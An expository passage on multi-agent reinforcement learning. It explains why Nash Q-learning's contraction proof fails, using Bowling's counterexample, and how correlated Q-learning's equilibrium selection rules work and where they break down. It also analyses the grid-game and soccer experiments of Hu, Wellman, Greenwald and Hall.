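Together these inequalities again give v̂ ≥ v − d. In both cases, exchanging Q and Q̂ gives v ≥ v̂ − d, so the values differ by at most d. After discounting, the backed-up entries differ by at most γd.

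The proof works because, under each condition, a player's value depends only on its own table. At a global optimum, player i's value is the largest entry in that table, and at a saddle point it is player i's minimax value. Nash-Q therefore backs up the same values as Friend-Q under Condition A, and the same values as Foe-Q with every other player as a foe under Condition B. Shoham and colleagues credit Littman with the most explicit statement of this equivalence. The equivalence also removes the computational difficulty, because a learner can find the largest entry by scanning the table and the minimax value by linear programming. It needs the quadratic program only for stage games that the theorem does not cover.

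Nash-Q also needs Littman's friend-or-foe labels, because someone has to decide whether the agents update with global optima or saddle points. In the stag hunt, that decision determines whether they learn a value based on a payoff of 3 or 1.

### Bowling's counterexample

The 1998 version of the theorem did not separate Conditions A and B. It allowed each stage game to have either a global optimum or a saddle point. Its proof compared global optima with global optima and saddle points with saddle points, but did not cover pairs of tables in which one stage game has a global optimum and the other has a saddle point.

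Bowling's counterexample uses a state s₀ in which the players' actions make no difference. The reward there is 0, and the game always moves on to s₁, where each player has two actions. Consider two sets of Q-values that agree everywhere except at s₁. The payoffs contain a small number ε, set here to 0.1. In the first set, which can be called Harmony, the stage game at s₁ is:

| Harmony | Left | Right |
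|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1.1, 1.1 | 0.9, 1.0 |
| **Down** | 1.0, 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8 |

The other set can be called Dilemma, because its stage game is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| Dilemma | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.8, 1.1 |
| **Down** | 1.1, 0.8 | 0.9, 0.9 |

Every payoff in Harmony differs from its counterpart in Dilemma by exactly 0.1, so the distance between the two sets of Q-values is 0.1.

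In Harmony, Up gives Row 0.1 more than Down whatever Column does, and Left gives Column 0.1 more than Right whatever Row does. The only equilibrium is therefore "Up, Left", with a value of 1.1 for each player. In Dilemma, Down and Right are each better by 0.1 whatever the other player does, so the only equilibrium is "Down, Right", with a value of 0.9.

Backing up the values at s₀ with γ = 0.9 gives 0 + 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 for Harmony and 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for Dilemma. The distance between the tables grows from 0.1 to 0.18, whereas a contraction with factor 0.9 would have reduced it to at most 0.09. In general, tables ε apart end up 2γε apart, so the distance grows whenever γ is above 1/2.

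Each of these stage games satisfies the 1998 assumption. "Up, Left" is a global optimum in Harmony because it gives both players 1.1, the highest payoff in the table. "Down, Right" is a saddle point in Dilemma because a player who sticks to it gets 1.1 instead of 0.9 if the other player switches.

Both halves of the contraction proof fail on this pair. The argument for global optima requires Dilemma's equilibrium to pay Row at least as much as "Up, Left" does in Dilemma, but the equilibrium pays 0.9 and "Up, Left" pays 1.0. The argument for saddle points requires Up to guarantee Row at least 1.1 in Harmony, but Up pays Row only 0.9 if Column plays Right.

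The example also shows that having a unique equilibrium is not enough. In their 1998 abstract, Hu and Wellman recommended the algorithm for games with a unique Nash equilibrium and suggested combining it with other learning techniques when there are several. Bowling and Veloso also listed uniqueness among its requirements. Harmony and Dilemma each have one equilibrium, and in both games each player has a single best action regardless of what the other does. Every selection rule must therefore choose that equilibrium, but the backup is still not a contraction.

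### The tie between the two games

The equilibrium value changes by 0.2 between Harmony and Dilemma, although no payoff changes by more than 0.1. We can find where the value changes by making each payoff a weighted average of its values in the two games and gradually shifting the weight from one game to the other.

| Weight on Harmony | Row's gain from Up instead of Down | Equilibrium | Value to each player |
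|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 | Down, Right | 0.9 |
| 0.25 | −0.05 | Down, Right | 0.875 |
| 0.49 | −0.002 | Down, Right | 0.851 |
| 0.51 | 0.002 | Up, Left | 1.051 |
| 0.75 | 0.05 | Up, Left | 1.075 |
| 1 | 0.1 | Up, Left | 1.1 |

On either side of the halfway point, the value changes smoothly and slowly. At the halfway point itself, it jumps by 0.2.

With equal weights, Row gets 1.05 if Column plays Left and 0.85 if Column plays Right, whatever Row does. Column likewise gets 1.05 if Row plays Up and 0.85 if Row plays Down, whatever Column does. Both players are indifferent between their actions, so every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. The slightest change in the payoffs breaks both ties. Switching from Down to Up leaves Row's own payoff unchanged but raises Column's by 0.2, and Column's simultaneous switch from Right to Left does the same for Row.

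Ties are harmless in single-agent Q-learning because the agent gets the same value from any of the tied actions. In a stage game, however, one player's choice between tied actions can greatly change another player's value.

Friend-Q and Foe-Q would each back up the same value from Harmony as from Dilemma. Row's largest entry is 1.1 in both tables, so Friend-Q would back up 0.99 from either. Row's minimax value is 0.9 in both, so Foe-Q would back up 0.81. The Nash value jumps from the friend value to the foe value because Nash-Q uses both players' incentives, the feature that was supposed to make it more general.

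Reducing the discount factor does not make the lemma true, because for every discount factor above 0 the backup magnifies the differences between some tables. With γ = 0.4, the backup reduces the distance between Harmony and Dilemma from 0.1 to 0.08, but it increases the distance between two weighted averages of them that put weights of 0.499 and 0.501 on Harmony. The payoffs in these two tables differ by at most 0.0002, while their equilibrium values still differ by 0.2. After the backup the distance is 0.08, which is 400 times what it was. Tables closer to the tie make this ratio arbitrarily large.

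*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) treats the lack of a contraction as a defect that is separate from the existence of several equilibria and that remains even after the agents agree on a selection rule. Switching between two equilibria of the same stage game can also make the value jump, but Bowling's example has no second equilibrium to switch to.

The counterexample disproves the lemma but does not show that Nash-Q fails to converge. Nash-Q would converge on this game if the Dilemma payoffs were the actual rewards at s₁ and play ended there. The estimates at s₁ would then approach those rewards. Once every estimate is within 0.05 of its limit, Down and Right are also the better actions in the estimated stage game, and from then on the entry at s₀ moves towards 0.81. The estimates cross the jump at most a finite number of times because it lies some distance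 from the limit.

The jump in value causes lasting problems when the estimates keep returning to a tie. Noise can make this happen. Suppose the expected rewards at s₁ are those of the halfway game and the observed rewards fluctuate around them. Sampling error then decides which actions look better, however small the error has become, so the target at s₀ can keep moving between 0.765 and 0.945. The estimates can also return to a tie without noise if the value that jumps feeds back into the tied payoffs.

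Some later results rule out the jump by assumption. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that Nash-Q's values converge in games that end after a fixed number of steps, provided that errors in the selected values shrink to zero whenever errors in the stage-game payoffs do. Every selection rule fails this requirement at the halfway game, because games with payoffs arbitrarily close to it have equilibrium values of about 0.85 on one side and 1.05 on the other.

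### The repaired condition

Bowling's repair requires that the stage games during learning and those of the limiting equilibrium Q-values either all have global optima or all have saddle points. This rules out comparisons between a game of one type and a game of the other, so the two cases in the original proof cover every comparison.

Bowling objected that the stronger assumption is hard to use. It applies to the intermediate Q-values as well as the game's rewards or final Q-values, and the intermediate values depend on the initial table, the learning rates and the order in which the agents explore. Even if every stage game satisfies the assumption, one update can also produce a stage game that doesn't.

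A small example shows both problems. Two players each choose A or B, and the game ends after one move, so the correct Q-values are the rewards. Each player gets 10 if both choose A and 0 if both choose B. If they differ, the one who chose A gets 4 and the other gets 2. A is better for each player whatever the other does, and "A, A" is a global optimum. Suppose the tables start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5, and the players try the joint actions in the order shown.

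| After trying | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B | Global optimum? | Saddle point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| A, B | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| B, A | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | No | No |
| A, A | 5, 5 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | Yes | No |

After the second trial, the estimates resemble Chicken. Row's highest entry is at "A, B" and Column's is at "B, A", and neither condition holds. If the players had tried "A, A" first, the estimates would have had a global optimum throughout. So whether the same game with the same starting table meets the theorem's assumption depends on the order in which the players explore.

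Nash Q-learning can still converge after an early violation of the condition. The contraction argument works from any starting table, so the condition only has to hold from some step onwards, as it does here once the players have tried "A, A". But nobody can tell beforehand whether such a step will come, because in a game with many states the payoffs of each stage game include estimated values from later states, and those change during learning. Bowling and Veloso call it "impossible to predict" whether the assumption will stay satisfied while the agents learn. Shoham and colleagues add that a game is extremely unlikely to satisfy the assumption at all.

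Even in a common-interest game, the first stage games may have no global optimum if the two players' Q-tables start with their highest entries at different joint actions. Starting with identical tables avoids this, because identical rewards keep the tables identical and every stage game then has a global optimum.

Hu and Wellman's 2003 journal version adopts the stricter wording. Convergence depends on restrictions on the stage games that arise during learning, and a single type of equilibrium must apply to all of them. Only the claim about convergence needed to change, not the algorithm. Shoham and colleagues mention a "local debate" about the original formulation, which they regard as settled by Bowling's paper, Littman's friend-or-foe paper and this journal version.

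Later work has kept the condition in this form. *Reinforcement Learning for Finite Space Mean-Field Type Games* repeats it, for all steps and all states, as the classical assumption for Nash-Q. Rawat applies it to every stage game encountered during learning and calls it restrictive. Garrido-Merchán stresses that the same one of the two types must hold for the whole run and that this cannot be verified in advance, and concludes that the theorem is in effect limited to cooperative and zero-sum games. The stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma are exceptions to that limit. A summary that requires only that each stage game have "a global optimum or a saddle point" restores the 1998 assumption that Harmony and Dilemma refute.

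No comparable theorem has replaced the Nash Q-learning proof for Nash equilibria in general. *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2026) still describes Nash-Q's convergence as established "under restrictive assumptions", and *Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Value Iteration for General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (2026) calls the general convergence theory under Nash equilibria largely underdeveloped.

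The conditions are sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Hu and Wellman ran experiments on two grid games in which the conditions were violated. Learning always converged in one game and sometimes failed to converge in the other. The mean-field study also reports that the algorithm seems to work well in practice when the assumption does not hold.

Rawat's simulations of two competing firms are another example. The firms choose quantities in one game and prices in the other. Neither game has a global optimum, since each firm does best when its rival doesn't compete, and neither equilibrium is a saddle point, since a firm can hurt its rival by sharply raising output or cutting its price. Over 20 runs of 50,000 iterations, Nash-Q's average quantity was 2.89, against an equilibrium quantity of 3, and its average price was 4.00, the same as the equilibrium price. But these games are an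 easy test because they have only one state. Any future value is the same after every joint action, so the correct differences between a firm's Q-values come from immediate profits alone. A jump in the equilibrium value therefore cannot change which actions are best replies in the limit, though it can when different joint actions lead to different states.

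## Correlated Q-learning and the choice among several equilibria

Outside the narrow conditions of its theorem, Nash-Q needs a quadratic program or an exhaustive search at every step, and its values depend on which Nash equilibrium the solver returns. Greenwald and Hall responded to both problems with correlated Q-learning (correlated-Q), which backs up the players' payoffs in a correlated equilibrium of the stage game. This removes the computational problem but makes choosing an equilibrium harder, because a stage game often has many more correlated equilibria than Nash equilibria. The selection rules that Greenwald and Hall added leave part of that choice open.

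### The linear program

In Chicken, the mediator's distribution over joint actions consists of four probabilities: w that both drivers yield, x that Row yields and Column dares, y that Row dares and Column yields, and z that both dare. They cannot be negative, and they add up to 1.

Suppose the mediator tells Row to yield. Row can infer that Column will yield with probability w/(w + x) and dare with probability x/(w + x). Obeying therefore earns (6w + 2x)/(w + x), while daring earns 7w/(w + x). The denominators cancel, so Row is willing to obey if 6w + 2x ≥ 7w. Each instruction to each driver gives one such condition:

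- Row, told to yield: 6w + 2x ≥ 7w, or x ≥ w/2
- Row, told to dare: 7y ≥ 6y + 2z, or y ≥ 2z
- Column, told to yield: 6w + 2y ≥ 7w, or y ≥ w/2
- Column, told to dare: 7x ≥ 6x + 2z, or x ≥ 2z

All four conditions are linear. A Nash equilibrium must also satisfy wz = xy, because the two drivers randomise independently, and this constraint makes the Nash problem nonlinear.

Because the conditions are linear, the set of correlated equilibria is also convex, meaning that any weighted average of two correlated equilibria is a correlated equilibrium. Nash equilibria lack this property. In Chicken, averaging the two deterministic equilibria gives the traffic light, with x = y = 1/2, which violates wz = xy.

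A linear program can therefore find the correlated equilibrium that maximises any weighted sum of the players' payoffs. Greenwald (2005), in *Multiagent Learning in Games*, sets up the program for Chicken with the total payoff, 12w + 9x + 9y, as its objective. Adding the constraints x ≥ w/2 and y ≥ w/2 gives x + y ≥ w. Since x + y = 1 − w − z, this means w ≤ (1 − z)/2. The total payoff equals 9(1 − z) + 3w, so it is at most 10.5(1 − z). It reaches 10.5 only if z = 0 and w = 1/2, which forces x = y = 1/4.

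| | Column yields | Column dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Row yields** | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| **Row dares** | 1/4 | 0 |

Each driver expects 5.25, for a total of 10.5. Among the Nash equilibria of Chicken, the mixed one has the highest total, 28/3, or about 9.33. A driver told to yield expects 14/3 whether they obey or dare, so the program has raised the probability of mutual yielding as far as the drivers' incentives allow.

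With n players and m actions each, the program has mⁿ unknowns and n × m(m − 1) obedience conditions. For two players with six actions each, that is 36 unknowns and 60 conditions, whereas the exhaustive search for a Nash equilibrium had 3,969 pairs of action sets to try. Each player's table already has as many entries for that state as the program has unknowns.

### Four selection rules

Row can get only three values in Chicken's Nash equilibria, but any value from 2 to 7 in its correlated equilibria, because the mediator can mix the two deterministic equilibria in any proportion. Some correlated equilibria also have a lower total payoff than every Nash equilibrium. With w = 0, x = y = 2/5 and z = 1/5, both drivers are willing to obey the mediator, yet each expects only 3.6.

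Greenwald and Hall proposed four rules for choosing from this set. Later versions of the work renamed the republican rule "plutocratic" and the libertarian rule "dictatorial".

| Rule | What it maximises | Values in Chicken (Row, Column) |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of the players' payoffs | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Egalitarian | The smallest payoff of any player | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Republican | The largest payoff of any player | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
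| Libertarian | The payoff of one particular player, here Row | 7, 2 |

All four rules remain easy to compute. The utilitarian and libertarian objectives are already linear. For the egalitarian rule, the learner adds a variable to the linear program, constrains it to be no greater than any player's payoff, and maximises it. For the republican rule, the learner solves one linear program for each player and keeps the solution with the largest payoff.

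### A unique objective with several divisions

Greenwald and Hall argued that such a rule makes the equilibrium value unique. The republican rule does not do so in Chicken, where the largest payoff is 7 in both deterministic equilibria but Row gets 7 in one and 2 in the other. The other rules can fail in the same way. Each has a unique maximum for its objective, but a backup needs a value for each player, and several divisions of the payoffs may reach the same maximum.

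Take a stage game in which Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 3, 1 + δ | 0, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Here δ is a small number, positive or negative. "Up, Left" and "Down, Right" are both equilibria, with totals of 4 + δ and 4. The utilitarian rule selects "Up, Left" if δ is positive, which gives Row a value of 3, and "Down, Right" if δ is negative, which gives Row a value of 1. If δ is 0, every mixture of the two equilibria has a total of 4, and Row's value can be anything from 1 to 3.

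The maximum total changes smoothly, from 4 to 4 + δ, but its division between the players jumps. Column's value jumps by about as much as the other player's, in the opposite direction. A second criterion to break ties would define the values at δ = 0 but would not remove the jump.

The egalitarian rule does not jump in this game. Near δ = 0 it mixes the two equilibria about equally, giving each player roughly 2. But it too can jump when the payoffs are slightly different. In the examples below, two matching joint actions are equilibria with the payoffs shown, and both players get 0 if their actions don't match. The last two columns give the selected values, rounded, on either side of δ = 0.

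| Rule | One equilibrium | The other equilibrium | δ just below 0 | δ just above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 3, 1 + δ | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Egalitarian | 1, 5 | 1 + δ, 1 | 1, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Republican | 3 + δ, 1 | 1, 3 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Libertarian, for Row | 3 + δ, 1 | 3, 5 | 3, 5 | 3, 1 |

The libertarian rule does give Row a unique value, because Row's payoff is its objective, but Column's value changes from 5 to 1.

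Even if the total payoff is unique, a utilitarian designer has to consider how it is divided when a game has several stages. The division at one stage affects the players' incentives at the stage before, and so the total they can reach there. Ramsey and Szajowski give an example in *Correlated Equilibria in Competitive Staff Selection Problem*. Two department heads interview the same candidates one at a time, and each needs to hire one. A candidate's expertise is a random number between 0 and 1, and the heads cannot return to someone they have both rejected. If both want the same candidate, each has an even chance of hiring them.

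Suppose that a department loses 1/2 if its post goes unfilled, and that two candidates remain. If the first has an expertise below 1/2, each head wants the other to hire that candidate and leave the last one free, so the heads are in much the same position as the drivers in Chicken. One utilitarian equilibrium always has head 2 hire the weak candidate, which by the paper's formulas gives head 1 a value of 9/16 and head 2 a value of 7/16. Another reverses the roles, and a third gives each head 1/2. The values sum to 1 in all three, so the utilitarian rule does not determine which to choose.

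With three candidates, how the tie is broken affects the total. A head who expects only 7/16 from waiting will hire a first candidate with expertise between 7/16 and 1/2, whom both heads would reject if each expected 1/2. Hiring that candidate raises the total because it leaves the other head alone with two candidates to choose from. The unequal division gives a total of about 1.193, and the equal one gives 1.188. Ramsey and Szajowski prove that with three or more candidates only the unequal equilibria reach the highest total, and they note that simple recursion cannot find that maximum. Multi-agent value iteration uses this kind of recursion, selecting an equilibrium at each state from the current values of the next.

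### Why no contraction bound survives

The utilitarian jump can make a backup magnify a small difference between tables. Suppose a state s₀ has a reward of 0 and always leads to the first game above, with γ = 0.9. Two sets of tables differ only in a single entry, because δ is 0.001 in the first set and −0.001 in the second. After one backup, Row's value at s₀ is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 in the first set and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 in the second. The distance between them has grown from 0.002 to 1.8, a factor of 900.

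If δ is ten times closer to zero in both tables, the factor becomes 9,000. It has no upper bound, so the backup is not a contraction, which would require a factor below 1. Measuring distance differently, for instance by giving some states more weight, does not help, because a contraction in any norm is continuous and this backup is not.

Unlike in Bowling's counterexample, both equilibria exist on both sides of δ = 0, and only which one the rule selects changes. The two kinds of jump have independent causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the other.

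The set of correlated equilibria is convex, so a rule could mix the two equilibria, shifting probability gradually from one to the other instead of switching at δ = 0. But Row's backed-up value would still have to move from 0.9 to 2.7, and a contraction requires it to change by less than δ does. The shift would therefore have to stretch over a range of δ more than 1.8 wide. Within that range the rule would often put weight on the equilibrium with the smaller total, so it would no longer be utilitarian. Gradual mixing also could not repair Bowling's example, because each of the two games there has only one correlated equilibrium.

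A Markov game can have a solution even without a contraction. Greenwald and Zinkevich (2005), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Correlated Equilibrium Policies*, prove that stationary correlated equilibrium policies always exist. This already followed from the existence of stationary Nash equilibria, but they wanted a fixed-point proof that could motivate an algorithm, as Banach's theorem motivates value iteration for a single agent. Without a contraction, however, nothing ensures that repeated backups reach the fixed point.

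As in Bowling's example, the jump prevents convergence only if the estimates keep returning to the tie. In many games they do not, and correlated-Q can then converge. No selection rule guarantees convergence in all general-sum games, a result Greenwald attributes to joint work with Zinkevich and Littman.

### Who does the selecting

A central program can apply the selection rule once, draw one joint action and give each player its part, so the players always act on the same equilibrium. *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues for this arrangement when choosing which agent should lead, because self-interested agents may not agree on a procedure, whereas delegating the choice to a trusted mediator always produces a consensus. It describes correlated equilibrium as the simplest form of mediation. Stronger mediators can act on the players'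 behalf.

Without a referee, each player must run its own copy of the learner, and the copies may select different equilibria even if they share a selection rule. At δ = 0, the utilitarian program has many optimal solutions, and a solver returns whichever it reaches first. If Row's solver returns "Up, Left" and Column's returns "Down, Right", they play "Up, Right" and get nothing. If each player applies its own version of the libertarian rule, their selections will normally conflict.

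Copies that agree on the equilibrium still need a common random draw. Suppose both drivers compute the distribution with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 0, but each draws from it privately. Each then dares independently with probability 1/4, so they collide in one meeting out of sixteen, and each driver's expected payoff drops from 5.25 to about 5.06. Drawing independently is also not an equilibrium, since a driver whose opponent yields with probability 3/4 expects 5.25 from daring and 5 from yielding.

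Giving both copies the same random seed would make the draws match, but it would also let each driver work out the other's instruction. Whenever the draw assigned "yield" to both, Row would know that Column was about to yield, and would dare. The equilibrium therefore requires that neither driver know the other's instruction. With a public draw, the drivers can only randomise among Nash equilibria, which limits their total to 9.33. Private instructions from a referee raise it to 10.5.

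Garrido-Merchán points out that separate agents can fail to coordinate even when they have the same payoff. In a general-sum game, they may also prefer different equilibria.

Players who adapt to each other without a referee can settle on an equilibrium that none of the welfare rules would pick. In Greenwald's example, a game named after the QWERTY keyboard, two players each choose D or Q. They get 5 each if both choose D and 4 each if both choose Q. If they differ, the one who chose Q gets 3 and the other gets 0. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules both select D. But when players reply to a sample of recent play and occasionally make mistakes, the process selects Q for all six combinations of memory length and sample size that Greenwald lists. Q is the safer choice because it earns 3.5 on average against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, while D earns 2.5.

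Researchers are still looking for ways to reach a chosen equilibrium with less central control. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback*, a designer specifies the welfare objective, but each agent observes only the states and its own rewards. In every round, each agent sends one randomised bit to signal whether it is content, which helps guide the group towards equilibria that score well on the objective. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) aims for Pareto-efficient correlated equilibria, meaning that no other correlated equilibrium makes one player better off without making another worse off. In some games, this criterion leaves more equilibria to choose from than a utilitarian one does. When δ is slightly above 0 in the example above, both deterministic equilibria are Pareto-efficient, although Row gets 3 in one and 1 in the other.

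### What problem the method solves

Shoham and colleagues criticised this line of research in their 2003 survey, partly because it needs a referee. They called its fundamental flaw "unclarity about the problem or problems being addressed". If several equilibria exist, the players need an oracle to coordinate them, and if they have an oracle, it is unclear why they should use learning to coordinate. In their view, correlated-Q makes this difficulty explicit by assuming a correlating device. They did not object to that assumption, but they did not accept ease of computation as a reason to adopt it. A linear program returns some distribution, but nothing ensures that the players will have a signal with that distribution when they play.

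They also asked why an equilibrium of each stage game should matter to players in a longer game. This objection is too strong when the stage games are built from a policy's own Q-values, because a policy that plays an equilibrium in each of them is also an equilibrium of the Markov game. It has more force during learning, when the Q-values are provisional and a stage-game equilibrium may not be a good choice for any player.

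Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, illustrate the difference between finding an equilibrium and playing well:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Down** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |

Down is better for Row whatever Column does, and Column's best reply to Down is Left, so "Down, Left" is the only equilibrium of the stage game. Nash-Q and correlated-Q would therefore both select it under any selection rule, and Row would get 2 per round. If Row kept playing Up instead, an attentive Column would learn to answer with Right, and Row would get 3. Someone who wants a program to earn as much as possible against adaptive opponents therefore has little reason to have it compute equilibria of stage games.

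The same article distinguishes five purposes for research on multi-agent learning, one of which can be used to defend correlated-Q. Under what Shoham and colleagues call the computational agenda, a learning algorithm is an iterative way to compute a property of a game, such as an equilibrium. They consider such algorithms seldom the most efficient choice but sometimes useful as "quick-and-dirty methods". A designer with a simulator of the game could run correlated-Q in this way. The central program holds all the tables, the selection rule expresses the designer's preference, and the oracle is part of the software. Gordon's *Agendas for multi-agent learning* adds two agendas, modelling and design, for the problems that researchers have to settle before any agent starts to learn.

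The defence applies only to a designer who can recommend actions but not enforce them, such as a traffic authority. A designer who controls every agent has no use for an equilibrium, because the agents cannot deviate. In Chicken, that designer would make both drivers yield, for a total payoff of 12, instead of accepting the obedience conditions and getting 10.5. A designer who can only recommend actions must also supply the private signals when the players act, as well as during the computation.

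Convergence matters more when correlated-Q is viewed as a solver. A learning agent may still earn good rewards if its values never settle, but a solver then has no equilibrium to output. The designer can test a stationary policy that the solver produces by checking, for each player and each instruction, whether disobeying once, or from then on, would increase that player's expected return while the other players' policies stay fixed. Ordinary value iteration can solve this single-agent problem. If no player can gain by disobeying, the policy is an equilibrium even if the Q-values that produced it were still changing.

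## What the grid-game and soccer experiments found

The convergence proofs cover few general-sum games, so the early case for Nash-Q and correlated-Q rested largely on experiments in small grid worlds. The best-known experiments are in two 2003 papers, one by Hu and Wellman and the other by Greenwald and Hall. Learning usually succeeded in both, but every grid game they used has a deterministic equilibrium. Greenwald and Hall's measure can also indicate convergence when the values are not approaching an equilibrium.

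### Hu and Wellman's two grids

Two players start in the bottom corners of a 3 × 3 grid and move one cell at a time. If both try to enter the same non-goal cell, they bounce back. The game ends as soon as either player reaches its goal. In Grid Game 1, each player's goal is the corner diagonally opposite its starting cell. In Grid Game 2, both players head for the middle cell of the top row, and a barrier above each starting cell makes upward moves from there fail half the time.

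The players in Grid Game 1 can both reach their goals in four moves if they avoid each other. Many pairs of paths achieve this, all with the same values, so the game has a single equilibrium Q-function, and Nash-Q converged consistently. In Grid Game 2, the players' interests conflict because the only reliable three-move route runs through the bottom middle cell, which only one player can enter at the start. This game has three equilibrium Q-functions, and Hu and Wellman found that learning sometimes failed to converge. *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games* gives their success rate in this game as 79 per cent.

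Stage games in both grids violated the conditions of the convergence theorem. In Grid Game 1, the equilibria of the whole game are global optima, but the Q-values during learning can still produce stage games without a global optimum. Nash-Q recovered from these violations more reliably in Grid Game 1 than in Grid Game 2, where the equilibria of the whole game are not global optima.

Hu and Wellman also compared Nash-Q with single-agent Q-learning, in which each player ignores the other's actions. Pairs of Nash-Q learners were more likely to reach a jointly optimal path in both games. Even when only one player used Nash-Q, both did better than two single-agent learners. Hu and Wellman made these comparisons after training the players offline. An online version of Nash-Q, which balanced exploration against using what it had learned, improved performance further.

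### Where the three solutions come from

Grid Game 2 is small enough to solve by hand. Suppose a goal is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and γ is 0.8, as in the version of the game in *PAC Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for General-Sum Markov Games*. Row starts on the left and Column on the right, and each can move in, towards the middle, or up, through the barrier. Let v be Row's value at the start and w be Column's. If later play goes smoothly, the stage game at the start is:

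| | Column moves in | Column moves up |
|---|---|---|
| **Row moves in** | 0.8v, 0.8w | 0.64, 0.32 |
| **Row moves up** | 0.32, 0.64 | 0.32 + 0.2v, 0.32 + 0.2w |

The player who gets the middle route scores on the third move, so that route is worth 0.8² = 0.64. The other player arrives at the same time if the barrier lets it through, so its route is worth half as much. If both players move into the middle, they collide and start again. If both move up, each scores if its own move succeeds, and they start again if both moves fail.

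In one equilibrium, Row always moves in and Column always moves up, which gives Row a value of 0.64 and Column 0.32. A second equilibrium reverses the roles. In the third, which is mixed, each player moves in with probability about 0.82 and has an expected value of about 0.33. The players' total value is much lower there than in the other two because they collide often.

A learner that settles on "Row in, Column up" tends to stay there. With v = 0.64 and w = 0.32, moving in is better for Row whatever Column does, since Row earns 0.51 instead of 0.32 if Column moves in and 0.64 instead of 0.45 if Column moves up. The stage game then has only one equilibrium, and the next backup produces the same values. Early in learning, when v and w are near 0, the stage game has all three equilibria, and the selection rule determines which one the learner uses.

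If Row's copy of the learner selects the equilibrium that favours Row, and Column's copy selects the one that favours Column, both players move in and collide every time, even though each copy's Q-tables are stable. Rawat attributes divergence in Nash-Q to such mismatched selections.

### Greenwald and Hall's scores

Greenwald and Hall used both of these games, with 100 points for a goal and a penalty for collisions, and added Grid Game 3. After training, the players played each game repeatedly for 10,000 moves. The table gives the two players' average scores per game, or their total where they never finished a game.

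| Algorithm | Grid Game 1 | Grid Game 2 | Grid Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning | 100, 100 | 49, 100 | 100, 125 |
| Friend-Q | −10,000 each | −10,000 each | −10,000 each |
| Foe-Q | 0, 0 | 67, 68 | 120, 120 |
| Correlated-Q, utilitarian | 100, 100 | 50, 100 | 116, 116 |
| Correlated-Q, egalitarian | 100, 100 | 51, 100 | 117, 117 |
| Correlated-Q, republican | 100, 100 | 100, 49 | 125, 100 |
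| Correlated-Q, libertarian | 100, 100 | 100, 51 | −10,000 each |

Friend-Q's score amounts to losing a point on every move. In Grid Game 2, each player moves into the middle cell because it expects the other to leave it free. This can't explain the result in Grid Game 1, where a global optimum exists and the friend values are correct. Several pairs of first moves are equally good there, and two players who break the tie separately can fail to coordinate and both choose the middle cell.

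Foe-Q's score of 0 in Grid Game 1 means its players reached no goals and had no collisions. Each plans for an opponent whose only aim is to obstruct it, so it stays out of the way instead of crossing the grid. In Grid Game 2, its scores match what two players would get by always moving up. If x is the chance that a player scores, then x = 1/2 + x/4, because each player succeeds half the time, and both fail and start again a quarter of the time. This gives x = 2/3, or about 67 points per game. Always moving up is not an equilibrium, since either player could move in instead and score every time.

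In Grid Game 3, Foe-Q's players score 120 each, more than the 116 each under the utilitarian rule, but their policies are not an equilibrium. Like the results for two cautious drivers in Chicken, this shows that a high score is not evidence of equilibrium.

The libertarian players collide in Grid Game 3 because each selects the equilibrium that is best for itself. They don't collide in Grid Game 2, perhaps because the stage game has only one equilibrium to select once one player's value is well ahead of the other's.

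Ordinary Q-learning scored about as well as correlated-Q in all three games, although each player's table covered only its own actions. The scores therefore provide little evidence about whether equilibria are worth computing. Hu and Wellman found an advantage for Nash-Q over single-agent learning, but the two experiments used different training procedures and measures.

### Soccer

Greenwald and Hall's fourth game was a version of the soccer game that Littman had used to test minimax-Q. Two players on a small grid compete for a ball, and each can move in four directions or stay put. The program executes their moves in random order, and certain collisions transfer the ball. A player who carries the ball into the opponent's goal receives a reward of 100, and the opponent receives −100. An own goal reverses these rewards.

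The soccer game is zero-sum and has no deterministic equilibrium, because a defender who knows which way the attacker will go can always block the attacker. Correlated-Q learned the same values as Foe-Q, and both converged to randomised policies. Ordinary Q-learning did not converge, because it looks for a single best action, and an action stops being best once the opponent adapts to it.

Correlated-Q's success here is expected in theory, because its backup in zero-sum games is the same as minimax-Q's. The match with Foe-Q is a useful check on the implementation but not evidence about general-sum games. An informal replication, *Correlated Q Learning for Zero Sum Games*, also found that correlated-Q and Foe-Q reach the same randomised policy while ordinary Q-learning keeps changing.

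### What the convergence plots measure

Greenwald and Hall judged convergence by plotting how much a Q-value changed from one update to the next. They used a discount factor of 0.9 and a learning rate that fell towards 0.001. Each change equals the learning rate multiplied by the gap between the Q-value and its target, so a falling learning rate shrinks the plotted change even if the gap stays the same.

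Suppose an entry stands at 1.8 and its target keeps switching between 0.9 and 2.7, as it can when the utilitarian rule switches between two equilibria. With a learning rate of 0.001, each update moves the entry by 0.0009. On a plot scaled to the large changes early in training, that change looks like zero. If the two targets are equally frequent, the entry will also stay close to 1.8, which is not its value under either equilibrium.

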